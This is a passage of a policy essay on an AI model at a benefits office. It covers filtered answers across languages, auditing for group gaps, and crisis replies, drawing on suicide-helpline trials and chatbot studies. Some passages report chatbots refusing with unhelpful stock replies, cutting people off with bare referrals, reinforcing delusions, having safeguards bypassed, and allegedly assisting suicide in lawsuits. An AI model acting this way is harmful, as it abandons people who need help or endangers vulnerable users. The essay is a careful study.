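The accuracy gap grows from 10 points to 16. Spanish speakers go from seeing twice as many wrong answers as English speakers to seeing six times as many, 72 compared with 12. They also lose 160 more correct answers.

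The stricter threshold may still be good for Spanish speakers, who see 128 fewer wrong answers. With a harm of 9, that outweighs the loss of 472 correct ones. A wider gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the old threshold was better. The office should worry that the check sorts Spanish drafts almost at random. Of the drafts that fail, 79% are correct, compared with 82% of those that pass.

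Jones and colleagues found that when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, declining more often helped all the groups. The office can't retrain a commercial model, but it can do something similar by improving its Spanish search and guidance before it changes the threshold. If that takes months, it can send questions on the topics with the most confident errors to Spanish-speaking staff.

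### Translating the stock reply in advance

Fixed text has an advantage for people who don't speak the majority language, because a professional can translate it once and check it before anyone relies on it. When a model answers someone in Vietnamese at night, nobody can check the answer before that person reads it, and the office may employ nobody who would notice a mistake.

The United States has adopted this approach for emergency alerts. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone networks, decided that phone companies should support ready-made alerts in English, the 13 next most common languages and American Sign Language. An official picks a template, such as a tornado warning, and each phone displays the version that matches its language setting. The commission's staff approved the wording in January 2025. The phone companies' 30-month deadline starts when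 the order appears in the Federal Register, which had not happened by mid-2025, following a freeze on new regulations.

A federal health-care rule from 2024 rests on similar reasoning. It requires health programmes that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights or benefits, or when accuracy is essential. In October 2025 a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the translation requirement was still in force at the end of that year. The rule wouldn't cover an office that handles only food benefits, but one that also runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would have to consider it. Stock replies can easily meet such a requirement because a translator can review them in advance, but an assistant that translates English guidance for each claimant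 can't wait for a review.

But an emergency alert such as "Tornado warning: take shelter now" gives people the information they need, and everyone in the tornado's path needs the same message. A claimant who receives "I can't help with that request" still has no answer, even if the translation is perfect. The comparison with emergency alerts works best on the morning of a late payment, when the office can publish one checked notice in every language it serves.

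The choice also depends on the language. On average, models in the tests above refused Spanish requests about as often as English ones, so withholding a Spanish draft may deprive the claimant of a good answer. Fixed text is easier to justify in languages that models write badly, but those are usually the languages in which nobody has translated the stock reply. With 12 topics and four reasons for a block, each new language adds 48 replies to translate, check and keep current. The office could start with one general reply and a phone number in every language it encounters, and translate the full set only for the most common ones.

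The link in a translated reply should lead to a page in the same language, and the phone number should reach someone who speaks it. The software should choose the language from the claimant's question, because a borrowed phone or a library computer may be set to English. Someone who writes in hesitant English may prefer to read Spanish, so every English reply should offer the Spanish version. The office should also test each translation on readers, as it does with the English text. The Flesch-Kincaid formula won't help, because its weights were fitted to English, and Spanish words tend to have more syllables.

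### What the law requires

US law on disparate impact has become weaker. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and in 1974 the Supreme Court applied it to a school district that had failed to help Chinese-speaking pupils. Many federal agencies also wrote Title VI rules against disparate impact, but in 2001 the court decided that individuals can't sue to enforce those rules. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, and that December the Justice Department removed such liability from its own Title VI rules.

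Anyone who sues under Title VI therefore has to show that the office discriminated intentionally, which is difficult when the cause is a filter. Other duties don't depend on intent. Federal food-benefit rules have long required states to provide bilingual materials, and bilingual staff or interpreters, where enough low-income households share a language other than English. Some states go further than federal law. An Illinois act of 2003, for example, lets people sue state and local government over disparate impact.

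EU law gives claimants a stronger basis for a claim. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers social security and services to the public. It prohibits a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive doesn't mention language, so a Turkish speaker at a German benefits office would have to show that the practice disadvantages people of Turkish origin.

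The test of necessity is useful even for an office that will never face it in court. Blocking dangerous answers is a legitimate aim that may justify some difference between groups, but it can't justify a bad translation, because a good one would protect people just as well.

### Auditing the groups

The office should begin by recording the language of each question, which it can do automatically. It shouldn't guess anyone's ethnicity from their name, and it doesn't need to ask about nationality, since asking might frighten some people away. Reading level and disability won't appear in the log, so the office can ask about them in its reader tests and follow-up calls, where answering is voluntary.

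It should also compare the languages used in the log with the languages its claimants prefer. If a quarter of claimants prefer Spanish but only a tenth of questions are in Spanish, many Spanish speakers may have already given up on the assistant, and an analysis of blocked questions won't include them.

For each group, the office then measures the share of harmless questions blocked, the share of readers who understand the reply, and the share of people left without help after a false trigger. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting each gap at the 5% significance level.

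| Measure | Rates in the two groups | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions blocked | 2% and 5% | 590 questions |
| | 2% and 3% | 3,820 questions |
| Readers who understand the reply | 70% and 40% | 40 people |
| | 70% and 60% | 350 people |
| Left without help after a false trigger | 44% and 80% | 25 people |
| | 44% and 54% | 390 people |

For the first measure, caseworkers need to read only the blocked drafts, since nearly all questions are harmless. If the office blocks 5% of the 590 drafts, that is about 30. The caseworkers need to read the language well or have a translator's help.

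Suppose the office gets 300 questions a month in Vietnamese and wrongly blocks 15. It would need two months to collect 590 questions and more than a year to collect 3,820. Following up 25 people would take about seven weeks, or longer if some don't answer the phone. After one month, the 95% interval for the false-trigger rate would be 3.1% to 8.1%. Since the English rate is 2%, the office would have reason to suspect a problem but wouldn't yet know its size.

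In even smaller groups, a count of zero blocked questions may be due to chance. If the office gets 60 questions in Amharic and blocks none, the true rate could still be about 5%. The report should print "too few to tell" for such a group, because readers may take a zero to mean there is no problem.

A paired test avoids the wait. The office takes 500 real questions that caseworkers have judged harmless, removes the personal details, has a person translate them, and runs both versions through the whole system. Martorell and colleagues used the same idea, translating every request into seven languages. Suppose the system blocks 20 questions only in Vietnamese, five only in English and five in both. If language made no difference, the 25 questions blocked in only one language should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen about 0.4% of the time.

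The paired test is weaker because translated questions are tidier than real ones. Claimants misspell words, mix two languages in a sentence and use local names for benefits. The office should add some real questions from each group as it collects them, and ask community organisations for examples of how people phrase their questions.

The office should decide in advance how large a gap in failure rates requires action. The "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law, compares success rates instead and flags a gap when one group's rate is below 80% of another's. In the opening example, 99.1% of harmless English questions and 96.0% of Spanish ones end with help. The Spanish rate is 97% of the English one, so the office would pass easily, even though Spanish speakers are left without help 4.5 times as often. A better rule might require action when a group has at least one and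 a half times the English failure rate and at least 50 more failures per 10,000 questions. The second condition keeps the office from acting on very small differences, such as two failures compared with one.

Checking many groups produces false alarms. Ten groups and three measures give 30 comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant at the 5% level. The office can treat a first alarm as a reason to collect another month of data, unless the gap is so large that waiting would harm people.

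When a gap is real, the three measures show where to start. If the office blocks too many harmless questions in Spanish, caseworkers should find out which check blocked them and why. If readers misunderstand the reply, it needs a new translation. If they understand it but don't get help, someone should phone the number in Spanish and see what happens. The office should repeat the paired test in every language it serves whenever it changes the model or filter, because the language that did best with the old model may do worst with the new one.

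## Replying to people in crisis

A claimant whose payments have stopped might write to the benefits office that they don't want to be alive any more. Most chatbots respond by giving the number of a crisis line, such as 988, which people in the United States can call or text. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and did so in the first reply in 99.7% of them.

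A wrong answer about a food benefit can cost a claimant money, and a useless stock reply can waste their time. After a message like this one, either could lead to a death. As with the question about making insulin last, the office has to compare the chance that the AI's answer leads to a death with the chance that the stock reply does. Nobody can estimate either chance here, but researchers have measured how many people use a crisis service after seeing its number.

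### What a crisis line is worth

Crisis lines seem to help the people who reach them. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible support for adults with suicidal thoughts. Studies of phone lines and of chats with counsellors consistently reported that people were less distressed by the end. In a survey of one US chat service, 45% of suicidal users felt less suicidal afterwards. Many of these studies only compared the start of a contact with its end, so some people might have calmed down anyway, and the benefit may not last.

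On a moderated Dutch forum where people with suicidal thoughts talked to each other, 35% of those surveyed felt better after a visit, but 12% felt worse. So an office that wants to offer more than a phone number should choose a chat with counsellors over a forum.

Getting people to make contact is harder. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month take a test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch national helpline's website. Around 70% score above the cut-off for severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. If one person in ten calls the number, and a call is worth as much as a correct answer, the stock reply has a residual value of 0.1. The office can't improve the helpline, but it may be able to raise the share of people who contact it.

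### Trials of a fuller reply

Many social media platforms automatically show a crisis hotline to users who search for or post about suicide. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of a single-session intervention on social media. At the time of the test, little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines they are shown. Two other randomised trials compared a bare referral with a longer automated reply.

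*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial on Koko, an app where anonymous users post about what is troubling them and other users help them see it differently. In 2017 the app flagged 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis and showed all of them a list of crisis services. About half saw nothing more. The app asked the rest how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% chose "very likely". Those who chose any other answer saw a menu of reasons for not calling, and could tap one to read a few sentences about it. For example, someone who feared that a helpline would send the police could read that this happened in fewer than 1% of cases.

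Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of people who got the fuller reply said yes, compared with 39.8% of people who saw only the list, a relative increase of 23%.

Van der Burgt and colleagues found no gain from tailoring the Dutch helpline's advice to each reader's reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. They recruited 1,222 visitors to the helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to make contact. Everyone picked a reason, then half read the usual advice and half read a text about the reason they had picked, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Everyone then chose between a button to leave and a button to the helpline.

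| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers measured | Reported use of a crisis service | Clicks on the helpline button |
| Bare referral | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| Fuller reply | 48.9% | 33.1% |

The Koko trial relied on self-reports, and some people may have said they used a service only because they felt they should have. In the Dutch trial, self-reports differed from behavior: people shown the tailored text said they were more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55), but they clicked no more often. Clicks are also an imperfect measure, since someone who clicks may not go on to talk to anyone. And because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers couldn't count people who called the next day.

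Drop-out weakens the Koko result further. Only 41.3% of the people flagged answered the follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% with the fuller reply and 16.1% with the bare list, a gain of about four points instead of nine. A modest difference among the people who didn't answer could also have erased the gain. The two groups would have come out equal if 20% of those given the fuller reply had used a service, compared with 27% of those given the bare list. Jaroszewski and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly the same result, but that method can't correct for differences they hadn't recorded.

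In the Dutch trial, 36.8% of people left before the end, including 39.5% of those given the tailored text and 34.2% of those given the usual advice. The difference is just small enough that chance could explain it, but a longer reply may also make some people leave.

Another reason for caution is that Robert Morris, who co-wrote the paper on the Koko trial, co-founded the company, which sells safety services to social networks. Several of the Dutch researchers also had a stake in their trial's outcome because they work for the helpline, yet they reported that their text hadn't worked. A trial of Koko's menu by people with no connection to the company would be more convincing.

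The trials also reached different people. Koko's users were mostly young and had come to the app to talk to other users, and the most common reason they gave for not calling was "I just want to chat". Another 42.5% didn't want the police called, a concern that factual information can address. The Dutch participants had already found the helpline's website, and their most common reason was that their problems weren't serious enough. That belief is harder to change in a few sentences. Koko's designers had found a similar belief among their users but left it off the menu because they couldn't know whether a particular person was mistaken.

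The trials' results may differ mainly because of their comparison groups. On Koko, only people with the fuller reply answered a question about whether they would use the services. In the Dutch trial, both groups answered such a question and gave a reason for holding back. If the questions help and the explanations don't, the Koko trial would show a gain and the Dutch trial would not. Two findings are consistent with this. On Koko, the reasons people explored made no measurable difference to whether they used a service. In the Dutch trial, about a third of each group clicked through to the helpline, compared with fewer than 10% of the website's usual test-takers who go on to its contact page. That higher rate could also be due to the participants being volunteers or to the choice between two buttons.

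Chance may explain some of the conflict between the two trials. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1.5 to 17 percentage points on Koko and from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 4 in the Dutch trial, so a true gain of 2 to 4 points would fit both. An office should expect a small improvement at best, and shouldn't rely on user ratings to detect it. About three-quarters of Koko's users rated its help as good, with no significant difference between the groups. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, participants gave good usability scores to a phone tool adapted from this kind of menu, but few of them used any crisis service.

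### How many flags are right

A referral can only reach people whom the software flags. On a test set of about 10,000 posts labelled by trained staff, Koko's classifiers flagged 64% of the posts about a crisis and correctly left 98% of the others unflagged. Of the posts they flagged, 90% were about a crisis. Jaroszewski and colleagues therefore expected about one in ten of the people in their trial to have been flagged by mistake.

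The true share was probably higher, because crises were rarer among Koko's users than in the test set. Those test results imply that about a fifth of the test posts concerned a crisis, but in the trial the app flagged only 5.4% of the 29,304 people who posted. The method used earlier for the office's blocked questions gives a new estimate. If c is the share of posting users who were in crisis, then

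0.64c + 0.02(1 − c) = 0.054

which makes c about 5.5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | about 1,030 | about 580 |
| Not in crisis | about 550 | about 27,150 |

By this estimate, 65% of the flags were right. When the app asked the people it had flagged, 65.5% said they were in crisis.

The close match is partly luck. The accuracy figures are for posts, but the 5.4% is for people, and someone who posts ten times has ten chances to be wrongly flagged. Three human moderators reviewed the less certain cases, which should have removed some mistakes. The estimate is also sensitive to rounding. It would be 56% if the classifiers correctly passed 97.5% of harmless posts instead of exactly 98%, and 74% if they passed 98.5%.

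People's own reports may also be wrong. Of those who didn't say they were in crisis, about half said the app had made a mistake, and the rest had posted about someone else. Yet among those who reported a mistake and later answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. They may have hidden a real crisis, for instance because they feared the police. Or the answers about service use may be unreliable, which would cast doubt on the trial's main result too.

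The benefits office would do much worse with the same classifiers, because it isn't a mental health service. Suppose 50 of its 100,000 monthly messages come from people at risk of suicide. The classifiers would find 32 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 other messages, so 98% of the flags would be mistakes. A widow who asked what happens to her husband's payments after his death might get a crisis number instead of an answer.

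The office can avoid most of that harm by adding the crisis number to the drafted answer and replacing the answer only when the draft itself is dangerous. A mistaken flag would then usually just add two lines of text to a claimant's answer. Because mistakes would do so little harm, the office could flag more messages and find some of the 18 people it would otherwise miss.

### How users and clinicians see referrals

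*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Both groups rated real examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07, almost exactly neutral, and the users' was 3.64. The difference is small for a survey of 53 people whose answers varied widely. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the ratings are weak evidence about the average refusal.

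The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals, who explained why people disagree about whether the same referral is responsible or dismissive. The professionals generally supported referrals because nobody can predict how a distressed person will read a chatbot's improvised answer. But one of them thought that giving only a crisis number could make it seem to users as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

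Several users objected to the referrals they were given. One avoided 988 because she feared the police would come. Another mentioned that alcohol now made him tired and was told to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. A third was angry at first but later decided the chatbot had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so the advice was easy for him to follow.

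The interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but fear of the police is also one of the main reasons on Koko's menu. One professional suggested asking whether the person would rather use 988 or a text line, so that the person decides instead of being told what to do. An office could put that question in a stock reply.

### What happens after the referral

The clinical objection to a bare referral is that it can end a conversation that was keeping someone engaged. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) made this their main concern in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They asked 43 US therapists and trainees to play fictional clients who revealed, one at a time, seven risk factors such as a job loss, a past suicide attempt or hopelessness. The therapists then judged each of the model's 829 replies against a clinical checklist.

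The model, OLMo-2-32b, nearly always expressed sympathy and encouraged the client to seek support. But it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking about the problem in 14%. Invitations became rarer as the client revealed more risk factors. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message.

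Judd and colleagues tested one open model from 2025, and only one therapist judged each reply. The newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026 mostly behaved differently. Their simulated user turned down every referral, up to ten times, saying things like "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". All but the three chatbots that repeated the referral longest offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the simulated user kept asking to talk, but these chatbots clearly didn't usually withdraw.

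Many of the chatbots stopped recommending outside help after people refused it. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the person's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide prevention volunteers learn to do.

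Repeating a crisis line's number isn't necessarily better than asking about the person's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested which approach leads more people to get help.

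Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them, as Koko's menu does. The researchers tested the chatbots with a scripted user through developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Still, all 17 chatbots would have scored nearly the same on a check of only their first replies.

### The argument against avoidance

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that some chatbots send people in crisis away mainly to protect their developers from liability. It cites estimates that 13 to 17 million US adults use general-purpose AI for mental health support. Some of them have nobody else to talk to, and others have had a bad experience with a crisis line. A teenager who describes their distress for the first time and gets a stock reply may not try again.

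Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to act more like the teachers, religious leaders and other laypeople who learn to notice a crisis, listen, and connect the person to help. A chatbot could ask directly about the danger, help write a safety plan or let someone practise a call to a crisis line. It should also tell the user that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, with stricter limits for younger children. The law could protect developers from liability if they show that their product follows agreed guidelines.

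Seven of the 14 authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot and supported the work. Two others work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. The authors disclose these ties, which don't make their argument wrong, but both companies could gain from it. Chatbot makers would face less legal risk, and LivingWorks might win business if developers adopted its methods. Jina Suh, one of the 14, also worked on the study by Tang and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

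The argument is stronger on the failings of bare referrals than on what should replace them. The low rates of contact in all these studies support the criticism, as does research cited by Judd and colleagues, in which asking people about suicide did not give them the idea and may even have reduced suicidal thoughts. Kaveladze and colleagues cite surveys in which users said that chatbots had helped them, but no trial in which longer conversations with a chatbot led to fewer suicide attempts or more contact with services.

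### Chatbots that kept talking

Longer conversations can also do harm. Judd and colleagues cite research in which chatbots reinforced a distressed person's delusions, and other research in which people got past a model's safeguards to obtain information that could help with a suicide attempt. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots may not keep to their safety limits in long conversations.

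The gravest accounts come from lawsuits. In June 2026 CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that a mother was suing OpenAI over her daughter's death, which she blames on ChatGPT's design. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was going to suffer. He said the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", its ancient Greek equivalent, came up 32 times in three sessions.

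That same month, eight US states sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. The states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the lawsuits shouldn't count as eight separate investigations. OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

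These are allegations, and even if the courts accept all of them, they won't show how often such conversations end in harm. As in the Air Canada case, it is also easier to sue over a bad answer than over a useless stock reply. A family can take the transcript of a long conversation to court, but if someone reads a crisis number, closes the window and dies, there may be nothing that looks like a wrong answer. This difference supports what Kaveladze and colleagues say about liability, but it doesn't make the conversations in the lawsuits any safer.

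California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to report on how they use their crisis protocols. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing mental health services. A benefits assistant is probably not a companion chatbot under SB 243, but its designers would find it hard to defend a lower standard.

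Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court but unhelpful to the person reading them. SB 243 creates that risk because a company can meet the law's referral requirement by giving only a hotline number. But the company can also say more than the law requires, which would address much of what Kaveladze and colleagues criticise.

### A reply the office could approve

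Koko's menu was fixed text, and so were the tailored messages in the Dutch trial. An office can therefore offer more than a number without letting a language model improvise. It could start with this:

"If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988. It's free and open day and night. Is anything making it hard to get in touch?"

The clinical checklist Judd and colleagues used favours naming the danger directly. "You seem to be suicidal" would do that, but it would alarm the roughly 2,000 claimants a month whom the software flags by mistake. A sentence that begins with "if" names the danger and suits all of them. A button marked "I'm not thinking about suicide" would let them return to their question, but the phone number should stay on the screen because some people will press the button to avoid attention.

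Other buttons could lead to short texts that a crisis line has approved.

| What the claimant chooses | What the next text covers |
|---|---|
| "I don't want the police to come" | When the line contacts emergency services, and how often |
| "I don't want to talk out loud" | How to text instead |
| "It isn't serious enough" | What other people contact the line about |
| "I'd rather talk to someone here" | A trained member of staff, with opening hours |

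The facts given about a crisis line must be current and true of that line. Koko's figure for police visits is from 2017 or earlier. A claimant who relies on it and is then visited by the police may never ask for help again.

The assistant should also deal with the stopped payment. Judd and colleagues list stressful events, such as losing a job, among the risk factors for suicide, and the missing money may be part of this claimant's crisis. If the check blocks the draft about the payment, the office should pass the case to a person that day rather than leave the claimant with two stock replies.

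The office can't realistically test all this alone. To detect a rise in reported use from 16.1% to 20.5%, as on Koko, it would need about 2,460 people. With 32 correctly flagged claimants a month, recruiting that many would take more than six years, even if all of them took part. The office would learn more by joining a trial with a crisis line and other public services. Every group in that trial should see the crisis number, as the people in the Koko trial did, and only what follows the number should be randomized.
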